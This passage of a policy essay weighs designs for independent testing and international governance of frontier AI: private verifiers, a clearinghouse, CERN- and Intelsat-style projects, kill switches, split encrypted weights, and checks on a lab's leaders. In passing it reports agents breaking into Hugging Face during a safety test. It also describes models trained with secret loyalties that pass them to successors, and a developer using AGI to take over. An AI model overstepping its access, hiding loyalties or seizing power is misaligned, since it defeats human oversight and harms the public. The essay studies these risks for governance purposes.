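The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals persuaded some writers to look outside government for testers. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, wants to separate the technical job of measuring what a model can do from the political job of deciding what to do about it. Accredited private verifiers would compete to do the measuring and report to the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, and elected governments would decide on fines and bans. (Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach.)

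Freedman expects the best verifiers to win the most work, and expects any that stop being independent to lose their accreditation. Whether this happens depends on who picks the verifier for each model, which the essay leaves open. If the developer picks, competition will reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes filling that gap with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Of the American proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform, but Gujarat's factories had to submit audits, and the board could close those that didn't. Even so, about 30% submitted none in a typical year. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse unless a law or large customers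 required an audit.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by function. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either, a guarantee that AISI lacks.

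One economic argument for public funding is that a good test benefits everyone who relies on the results, while its maker collects only part of that value (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*). Suppose a test that costs $I million to make is worth $20√I million to society. Spending $100 million would maximize the net benefit to society, but a private maker who captures 30% of the value would maximize profit by spending only $9 million. Tests also become less useful as models master the easier questions, and harder questions require rarer and more expensive experts. Esposito and Zhang want the questions in current use kept secret and the procedures published, which requires a custodian that no developer controls.

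| Design | Who pays | Who appoints the testers | What secures access | Who acts on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Mostly AI companies | The body, on FINRA's model | Goodwill at first, later a condition of US release | The body, with government backing |
| The companies' own authority | Probably the companies | Auditors need the authority's certificate | Voluntary membership | Unsettled |
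| Freedman's private verifiers | Left open | Government accredits them; the choice for each model is left open | Secure channels through CAISI | Congress, federal agencies and states |
| Council on Foreign Relations authors | Outside money for standards, companies for shared tools | A coalition of public-interest institutions | Contracts that tie funding to access | Left open; the certificate works mainly through trust |
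| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse assigns accredited auditors | Developers' consent when they join | Probably regulators under other laws |

Frazier would split testing by subject, with a private cybersecurity tester under the government's cybersecurity agency, a biology tester under the health department, and so on. The agency would either decide itself whether to block a model or review the case before a block took effect. Specialist testers would know their fields better, but developers might try to steer a model towards the most lenient tester.

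*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and station independent examiners inside the companies. Resident examiners can watch decisions as they happen, but they may come to adopt the company's views. A 2009 review for the New York Fed found that its bank examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they were stationed.

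States have started to act without waiting for these plans. Wilf-Townsend reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and that Connecticut's new AI law includes a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers. The president cannot dismiss the state officials in charge. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so legislators have time to require that auditors be assigned at random.

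### If the government ignores the findings

Honest audit readings reduced pollution in Gujarat because the pollution board used them to punish the worst offenders. Before the experiment, the board had barely looked at the audits because it assumed they were false. A government could just as easily ignore a tester's findings if it disliked them.

In an objection to Freedman's essay, a reader cited the June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked why an administration that had overridden the developer's assessment would honour a private verifier's measurement it disliked.

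Freedman's essay offers a partial answer, which is to publish the findings so that Congress, the states and the public can act on them. If the White House ignored a warning, a state could still restrict the model or customers could refuse to buy it. Publication would help much less if the White House blocked a model that testers had cleared, because no state can lift a federal export order.

Published tests would at least give judges and critics evidence to examine, which they mostly lacked in the Fable case. Wilf-Townsend also suggests giving testers long contracts that the government could end only through a formal process. A federal clearinghouse would be more exposed to political pressure, because the president could replace its head. But if it assigned auditors by public lottery, a new head would have little influence over who tested which model.

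### A small circle of experts

The people best able to test frontier models often know the people who build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no money from frontier companies.

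Testers who refuse money from AI companies can still have financial ties to them. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. These links don't show that anyone has softened or exaggerated a finding, and few people with the skills to do the testing would be free of them.

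Random assignment does little about this problem if all the testers in the pool come from the same circle. Checkers from outside that circle would help, and Gujarat used its engineering colleges in this way. For frontier AI, staff from national laboratories or universities could repeat a sample of each tester's work. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships, stable careers and conflict rules, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards one at an AI company.

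They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Both have ties too, since RAND runs research centres for the American armed forces and the Center has long accepted donations from technology companies. Their ties favour different interests, so pairing them might work if each could publish its own conclusions.

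### Secret results

Unlike FINRA's inspectors, a tester of frontier AI might discover something a foreign army would want, such as a working method of attacking power grids. Its early access to every leading model would also make it a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a body could become an informal branch of the intelligence services, without the safeguards that apply to official agencies. But if it avoided secret work altogether, it might miss dangers that an adversary would then find.

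One proposal would set three levels of disclosure before testers make their first secret finding. The public would see a rating, the developer would get confidential details, and only people with security clearances would see the most dangerous material. A small group inside the intelligence services would tell testers about current threats but would not write the tests.

This is a sensible division, but the government decides what counts as secret and who gets a clearance. It could classify the explanation for a bad rating, so that the public saw only the rating. Or it could withdraw a troublesome tester's clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer's. Freedman's private verifiers would have the same weakness, since accreditation wouldn't give them a right to see secrets. A law could require the tester to publish its rating by a fixed date, whatever else stayed secret, and to state how much of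 the evidence the government had withheld.

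## Does shared ownership by several states prevent capture?

An AI body inside one country is subject to that country's secrecy rules, courts and export orders. If several countries owned it together under a treaty, none of them could rewrite its purpose alone. Most proposals for shared ownership are modeled on one of two organizations that worked well for decades, the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva or Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network.

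### CERN and its treaty

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Its convention bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. A member that wanted secret weapons research done there would have to break both rules.

The convention also makes CERN an international organisation with legal immunities. Swiss police cannot enter its buildings without permission, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. An essay from Chatham House on a possible "CERN for AI" argues that this status and direct funding from governments make CERN less exposed to political pressure than any national laboratory.

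Members pay in proportion to national income but have one vote each, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and has the same vote as Estonia. Most decisions need a simple majority, while appointing or dismissing the director-general takes two-thirds of all members. Dues set by a formula, which diplomats call "assessed contributions", are safer than voluntary grants because a member can't choose to pay only for the projects it likes.

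Leaving CERN is unattractive because a country loses its vote and cannot take its share of the collider with it. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would withdraw to save about €20 million a year. Scientists protested, and the chancellor overruled the minister within two weeks. A country could lose much less by leaving an AI laboratory, since it might keep a copy of the model's weights.

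Treaty rules protect an institution less when one member pays a large share of its budget. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, accused the inspectorate's head, José Bustani, of mismanagement and sought his removal. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. Assessed dues are also hard to collect. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 without paying its dues for the previous two years.

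CERN has been an easier case because no government has much to gain from capturing it. A collider is no use in a war, and its discoveries appear in journals anyway. CERN is good evidence that many governments can run an expensive laboratory together for seventy years, but weak evidence of how they would behave if the laboratory held something their armed forces wanted.

### Intelsat

Satellite communications had obvious commercial and political value, and in the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a global system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it committed itself to an international system for three main reasons. It wanted a quick victory in the space race, and it wanted to bring satellite communications to developing countries before anyone else did, so as to win influence there. It also wanted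 to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries. (Forethought is a research nonprofit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do all the economically useful mental work that people can.)

In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's investment and votes were proportional to its expected use of the system. The United States got a 60.1% share, partly because the negotiators counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. New members would dilute everyone's votes, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

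The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently if those three supported it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

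To get a quick agreement, the United States had promised to renegotiate these terms later. New agreements in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and began to take management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. It is rare for a dominant member to give up a majority so peacefully, but the Americans had expected their technical lead to shrink and had already made the early choices they cared about most, such as the type of satellite.

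The members of an institution can agree to end its public role, even if a treaty stops any one of them from doing so alone. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then it faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and Washington had less use for it with the Cold War over. The private company filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and a competitor from Luxembourg bought it in 2025.

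Intelsat was also an easier case partly because armed forces built separate satellites for their secret traffic and had little need to take over the civilian ones. If a public laboratory ran the best AI model in the world, a military would find it much harder to build its own equivalent.

### A vote in an Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, applies the Intelsat model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and one or more AI companies would build the project's models under contract.

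The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would have votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include:

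- which company develops the AI
- limits on the values trained into it, for example to stop it being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether an outside country is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty

The proposal's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out.

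Suppose the United States wants to deploy a model and all eight other founders think it is unsafe. Under the main text, the eight can easily stop it, because deployment requires the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four can block it. Under the draft treaty, the result depends on who else has a vote, which the proposal does not fully settle.

| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs |
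|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only, because companies buy the 23% | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders, and other countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| The same countries, plus the 10% reserve | 100 | 52% | About 15 |

In the first row, the United States could deploy the model against the wishes of every other member, and could also rewrite the treaty. Countries outside the founding group would need more than 11 votes to prevent this. In the second row, one or two large buyers could supply the 8 votes the United States lacks, and the eight founders would still lose. The founders' condition is therefore the allies' main protection, and any real treaty should include it.

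Neither version lets the allies force the United States to act. If it opposed pausing a dangerous project, the others could never outvote it. The list of major decisions also omits the appointment of the project's head, so the United States could presumably make that choice alone. Turkey's president gained control of his central bank with little more than the power to choose its head.

The timing is a problem too. Forethought would replace the first treaty with a permanent one by 2045, or within five years of AGI if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members gained from waiting because the American lead was shrinking. But a country that controlled AGI might be further ahead than ever, so its allies would probably get better terms by settling the permanent rules before AGI is developed.

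### Several laboratories, one laboratory or a company

Bengio prefers a network of laboratories in several democracies to a single laboratory. If one of the democracies collapsed, or its laboratory lost control of an AI, the others would have systems of comparable power. The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of every government, although governments would pay most of the cost. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing and some of the money. The member governments would negotiate the funding together, because a government that paid alone might ask for military or economic advantages in return.

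Keeping several laboratories as backups for one another would be expensive. If a serious attempt at a frontier model costs $20 billion a year, five laboratories would need $100 billion a year. They would also share their discoveries, so a spy in the least secure laboratory could learn what all of them knew. Urenco, a uranium enrichment venture of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, lost secrets in a similar way. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs that Pakistan then used in its bomb programme.

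The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants one institution that governments control openly. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a board of political representatives, one from each member country. They argue that a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. The board would appoint the executive director and decide strategic questions but stay out of daily work, and two panels of independent experts would advise it. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it invested. Members could suspend or expel a country that obstructed the mission or passed on sensitive technology, something many international organisations can't easily do.

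The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join EU countries as founders. Despite the institution's name, its legal form would differ from CERN's. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body created under EU law, because they think a new treaty would take too long. The EU's supercomputing programme used this form and was running ten months after the first proposal. But EU governments can usually amend a Joint Undertaking's rules by a qualified majority, and the three outside founders would have no vote, so this form gives up much of the protection that makes CERN attractive.

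*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company into which countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain would bring a national laboratory or a private firm such as France's Mistral. The partners would share the expensive early stage of training, then each would adapt the model and run it in its own country. They could begin with two laboratories, a team of ten and existing open models. Tan and colleagues see a clear danger that governments will favour their own firms, so they would give no country a permanent quota of the work.

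Airbus itself had trouble keeping national politics out of its management. Until 2007 its parent company had a French and a German co-chief executive, to keep both governments content. Airbus also builds military aircraft, so a laboratory that copied its structure would have no particular protection from defence ministries. A company that must win customers has a reason to resist wasteful political demands, but it would have less reason to resist a defence ministry that could be one of its best customers.

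### What became of Europe's "CERN for AI"

In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI. The result so far is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which began in November 2025 as a "virtual institute" with €107 million for a pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). This funding is about 0.3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for the first three years.

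In October 2026 RAISE opened an online hub, a forum and an observatory for scientists who use AI. It also started a scheme for donations in kind, which can include models, computing and training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral among the first donors. Mistral and CERN also plan to build a large AI model for physics.

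This may help scientists a great deal, but RAISE has no frontier model to capture. It relies on gifts from companies that a more independent institution might have to criticise. The Commission also promised it access to "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that the EU wants to support. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this plan had stalled by the November summit.

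The Centre for Future Generations has warned that the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) "could end up being everything and nothing at once", and wants an independent institution with a central research hub. There is still time to create one, because the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* left RAISE's long-term governance and resources to be settled in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

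### If the host takes the data centres

A country can hold a small share of the votes and still have soldiers a short drive from the computers. Earlier joint projects suggest that the host's physical control often counts for more than the other partners' rights:

- Britain contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Congress, most of whose members did not know of the agreement, cut Britain off from the technology in 1946.
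- Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, in the 1970s and lent $1 billion towards it. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments, and France never delivered any enriched uranium. Iran did eventually get its money back.
- SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, kept copies of its records in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain some of them. The press revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT later moved its European records to Switzerland.

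The United States would be a particularly risky host. A 1945 law lets the president withdraw an international organisation's immunities by executive order, and a later act of Congress can override a treaty in American courts.

Forethought proposes three defences. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. And, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding country a piece, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

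The split weights are the most promising of these, because they would stop the host from simply copying a file. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Modern chips can do this inside a protected area that the data centre's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections with cheap equipment, and a government that had seized the building would have that access.

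Kill switches may have the opposite weakness of being too easy to use. Any of nine governments could shut down the project to win an unrelated argument, and a hacker who stole one government's codes could shut it down too. The host might also disconnect the switches before trying to take over the project. A safer design would make the chips stop unless several members regularly renewed their permission, though this would make accidental shutdowns more likely. Putting half the computers abroad would leave the host with the other half, which might be more than any rival had.

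Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts American control more openly. Under this proposal, the computers would be in the United States under American security, and Washington would consult its allies but make the decisions. The allies' protection would be their ability to leave and take their money, researchers and chip technology with them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories cannot do without.

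The allies' threat to leave is real, but it is most effective before the model exists. If they left after the United States had the weights and enough chips to run them, they would slow down the next model, but the United States could still use the current one. Belfield also doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection over AI.

A small host such as Switzerland would be less able to withstand retaliation if it seized the computers. But it would have trouble supplying enough electricity, and the United States seems unlikely to put its best AI under another country's jurisdiction.

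### If the members agree among themselves

Votes and vetoes protect member states from each other but don't protect outsiders. SWIFT served banks in almost every country, but the EU ordered it to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022. Although many people thought both decisions were right, they show that when the governments with power over an institution agree, they can use it against other countries even if it presents itself as neutral. An AI laboratory run by a group of allies could likewise help them carry out cyberattacks or apply economic pressure.

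Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance with Bengio's proposed ban on seeking military or economic dominance, because the research would be secret. Bengio would also link the umbrella organisation to the United Nations to give poorer countries some influence, but the link would achieve little without a right to inspect.

Forethought would instead give outsiders a reason to accept the project. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost this status would be excluded from all AI trade. The shares would be small. Half the 10% reserve would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity. The members would also decide who was in good standing, and the draft treaty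 provides no outside court for appeals. The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would be hardest to enforce once the members had AI so powerful that they no longer needed anything from those countries.

Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than an American one, because a leader who planned a surprise attack would have to persuade several governments and keep the plan secret. The project could also share edited safety-test results with rivals to reassure them. The point about persuading governments is plausible if the allies have real votes, but in Belfield's design they would only be consulted, so the US president would not have to persuade them.

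Rivals would be better protected as members. Forethought would invite China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. As a member, China could see some of the project's work and vote on it. It would also have more opportunities to steal the model weights, and the United States might not join on those terms.

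## How can an independent AI body be held to account?

Treaties, endowments and secure jobs make it harder for outsiders to control an institution. If these protections worked perfectly for a body that held a frontier model, a few officials could use the model as they liked, and no minister, judge or voter could stop them. This is the most serious argument against independence. Appointing well-intentioned first directors wouldn't answer it, because the same rules would protect whoever succeeded them.

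### Tucker's tests for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise isn't a good enough reason for a democracy to give power to officials whom voters can't remove, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide. Independence makes more sense when a government wants to make a promise that it will later be tempted to break, such as keeping inflation low. The same reasoning would apply to a promise never to use a public AI model against the opposition.

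*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) adds four tests. The legislature should set a stable goal, and officials should have limited discretion, make no major choices about distribution or basic values, and give public reasons for what they do.

A body that held frontier AI would be hard to give a clear goal. "Develop AI for the public good" is useless as a standard, since the body's directors could say that almost any use of a model met it. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, writes that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". The public must also broadly agree on the goal. Tucker thinks that low inflation passes this test and that environmental policy doesn't. With AI, people still disagree about whether anyone should build more powerful models. A clear goal would also help protect the body from capture, because new appointees can't easily change its purpose.

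Discretion is harder to limit, because a general-purpose model can write software, design drugs or plan a military campaign, while a central bank has only a few instruments. Legislators could pass a closed list of permitted uses, though they would have to revise it often. Tucker also wants officials to publish the principles they will follow, and to discuss decisions and then vote individually, so that disagreements are visible and no one person decides.

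The body fails most clearly on distribution and values. Whoever allocates access to a scarce model helps decide which companies, hospitals and countries get ahead, and whoever trains the model decides what it will refuse to do and how it answers questions about religion or abortion. Legislators could divide computing time among broad purposes themselves, but they could not settle the values behind millions of answers in advance.

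The body often couldn't give public reasons for its decisions, since some of its work would be secret. Tucker makes the same complaint about bank supervisors, who say they can't publish what they know about a bank, so legislators can't judge the supervision until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime. He also says independent officials do their jobs well because they want the respect of the public and their peers. Secrecy weakens that explanation, because people can't respect or shame officials for work they don't see.

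A testing body is easier to hold to account. "Report whether this model can help someone make a biological weapon" is a fairly clear goal, and the tester can leave politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

If a task fails the tests, Tucker would leave it with elected politicians. That is sensible for environmental policy, because voters can replace a government that handles it badly. It is less safe for frontier AI, because a government might use the model to make itself very hard to replace. As a compromise, elected politicians could choose the purposes and the budget, while independent officials would mainly have the power to refuse illegal or unsafe uses. Officials who can only refuse could still do harm by refusing in an emergency, but they couldn't do much with the model by themselves.

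Tucker also insists that the legislature must remain free to amend or abolish the institution, which conflicts with making its protections as permanent as possible. But an open vote to abolish the institution is much less worrying than a quiet dismissal, and a founding law could make dismissals hard while leaving abolition to an ordinary vote.

### Taking power with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that somebody who controls advanced AI could seize a country. Their argument starts from the fact that a coup needs many people to cooperate, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out decrees, and enough other people have to keep going to work. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

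If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, the plotters would need far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** The head of a government, army or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to train a model makes it serve them while it appears normal. If that model helps to build later ones, it may pass the loyalty on.
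- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use a model that is much better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy, and other people don't know how good it is.

An independent laboratory could make all three easier. Its leaders would have early access to the best model, secrecy would hide what they did with it, and job protection would make them hard to remove on suspicion alone.

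*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies that concentrated power isn't by itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration would fail. This is a fair demand, because a laboratory director has no army, and others can cut off the laboratory's electricity or send police into the building. But these checks are much weaker if the director is working with the head of government, who commands the police.

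Another reply is to spread the capability so that nobody has a monopoly. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing access with several independent institutions, such as legislatures and courts. Releasing the weights publicly would go further, but it would also give them to criminals and hostile armies.

A president who wanted to control the laboratory could also exploit the fear of a coup by accusing its leaders of plotting one and replacing them with loyalists. Someone outside the government should therefore have to examine the evidence before the leaders lose their jobs.

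### Could the first developer become a world government?

A note published by Forethought applies a similar worry to the whole world. Its argument has three steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board.
2. If AGI quickly leads to much more capable AI, the project gets far ahead before anyone else can react.
3. It could then automate most of the economy, build its own army, disarm other countries and stop them from developing similar AI.

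The project might never have planned to govern anyone, and it might give the power back, but that would be its own choice.

The second step is the least certain. Progress might slow down, competitors might catch up within months, or other countries might demand a share by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. Forethought accepts these possibilities and argues only that nobody can rule out a fast and concentrated advance.

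Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government is stronger, can watch it and can take it over. An independent public laboratory is more like a company than a government in this respect. Its host government could stop it, but then somebody would have to restrain the host, so Forethought proposes involving several democracies.

It supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree. If their chances are independent, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

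But leaders respond to the same wars and panics. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which each leader's chance of agreeing rises to 80%, and that it is otherwise about 17%, which keeps the average at 20%. The risk of all four agreeing is then about 2.1%, roughly thirteen times higher. Sharing control still helps a lot, but much less than the first figure suggests, and only if the project really needs all four leaders' consent.

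One reader of the note objected that it hardly matters who governs, because any AGI, even an obedient one, would lead to AI taking charge. If that is right, no committee or treaty would help for long. The checks below assume that people can still control the model.

### Checks on the body's own leaders

The first check is a set of published rules for what the body's models may do. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. The body's leaders could retrain a model to ignore such rules, so independent auditors would need to test the model that is actually in use and look for secret loyalties.

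Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to misuse the model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts for a hypothetical AGI project run by the US government. The board would need a simple majority for reversible decisions and a supermajority for more dangerous ones, such as using a newly trained model inside the project. A single worried technician could halt a training run, though only senior people could extend the halt. This makes starting harder than stopping, which seems right for a powerful model.

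Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to the government, partly to avoid giving the board too much power. She admits safety and strategy overlap, because fear of a rival can change how much risk people accept. She wrote before the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals, which would probably let a president fire the board's members.

The project would also need auditors with access to everything. The United States already has inspectors general, officials inside federal agencies who can demand records and hear complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise, and a separate team that only estimates risks, so that the people who want to proceed don't also decide how dangerous proceeding would be. But auditors can easily be removed, as when President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a single night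 in January 2025.

Staff may notice a problem before any auditor does. The US nuclear safety regulator lets employees challenge a technical decision before a three-person panel, and a colleague can present the case so that the objector stays anonymous. The panel has to resolve the disagreement, while some other agencies only pass complaints upwards. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

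Legislators and judges need the power to compel answers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes oversight bodies with subpoena power, and time limits after which an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire. The overseers also have to understand the answers. Tucker doubts that most legislators could explain the interest-rate formulas some economists want to put into law, and a frontier model is much harder to explain. A parliamentary committee would need its own technical staff and perhaps its own access to the model.

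Finally, the body could keep a public record of its decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that staff write each record before anyone acts on the decision. It would name the person responsible, and note any objection and what that person did about it. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would get a summary. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.)

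The supervisor must also be willing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They want institutions to publish whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a system.

### Which checks survive secrecy

| Check | What still works | What secrecy removes |
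|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The general rules and the list of banned uses | Detailed limits that would help an attacker |
| Divided authority | Nearly all of it, if everyone who must approve has a security clearance | Public knowledge of who objected and why |
| Internal audit | Full inspection by cleared auditors | Most of the published findings |
| Whistleblowing | Reports to cleared inspectors and legislators | A lawful way to take the evidence to the press |
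| Legislators and courts | Closed hearings, and a judge's approval in advance | Open debate, and most lawsuits |
| Public record | The number, dates and broad types of decisions | The evidence and the detailed reasons |

People rarely know that a secret operation has affected them, which makes it hard to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Approval in advance avoids this problem. In Britain, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve most warrants that let the intelligence agencies hack into equipment. In an urgent case the minister can approve the warrant alone, but the commissioner must review the decision within three working days.

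The public record can still be useful when parts of it are secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify a record's contents but never its existence. Readers who saw that military requests had risen from two a year to two hundred would learn something important, even if they couldn't read any of the requests.

But almost everything in the middle column depends on security clearances, which the executive can withdraw, as it did with Oppenheimer's. The law should let some overseers, such as members of the relevant legislative committee and a few judges, see the records without the executive's permission.

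### An urgent request from the military

Suppose a US Defense Department official tells an American AI body late on a Friday that hackers working for a foreign government are about to shut down hospital computers. The official asks the body to use its model to break into the hackers' server within six hours.

The request is realistic. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents showing that the US Army is trying to use autonomous AI agents to hack adversaries. The Pentagon's cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceed what its forces can carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The rules lag behind this demand. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal agencies were eager to use Anthropic's Mythos but had no clear guidance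 from the White House.

**Who decides.** The elected government should decide whether to attack the server, because that is a choice about war and diplomacy. The official should put the request in writing, with a name, a target, a legal basis and a time when the permission ends. The body should decide only whether the law allows its model to do the work and whether the model can do it safely. Its founding law could require more approval for more dangerous steps:

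- A duty officer could let the model analyse the hackers' software and help the hospitals to repair their systems.
- Breaking into the server would need two people, the duty director and a board member who doesn't report to the director. Either could refuse.
- Destroying data, or letting an AI agent spread to other computers, would need a supermajority of the board, because nobody could reliably undo it.

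The body would run the model on its own computers and give the department the results, but not the weights.

The directors could not check the department's intelligence in six hours, and officials might describe an attack as a defence. The safest response would be to protect the hospitals at once and approve the smallest reversible action against the server.

If the body refused, the president might want to overrule it. Tucker advises deciding beforehand how to handle such cases, for example by letting elected politicians formally extend an institution's powers for a limited time. A founding law could let the president overrule the body with a signed order that went to Congress the same day and expired after 72 hours. Presidents could abuse this power, but the signed orders would be evidence if they did.

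The U.S. Code already requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The same deadline applies after the military uses a cyber weapon, and the Code requires quarterly reports on whether such weapons are legal. If news of a sensitive operation leaks, the secretary must tell the committees immediately, according to the text on FindLaw.

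These rules have gaps. The department sends all the notices itself, after the operation. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the 48-hour rule doesn't change the oversight of operations that prepare for a later attack. An AI model would probably do much of its work at that stage, mapping networks and finding weak points.

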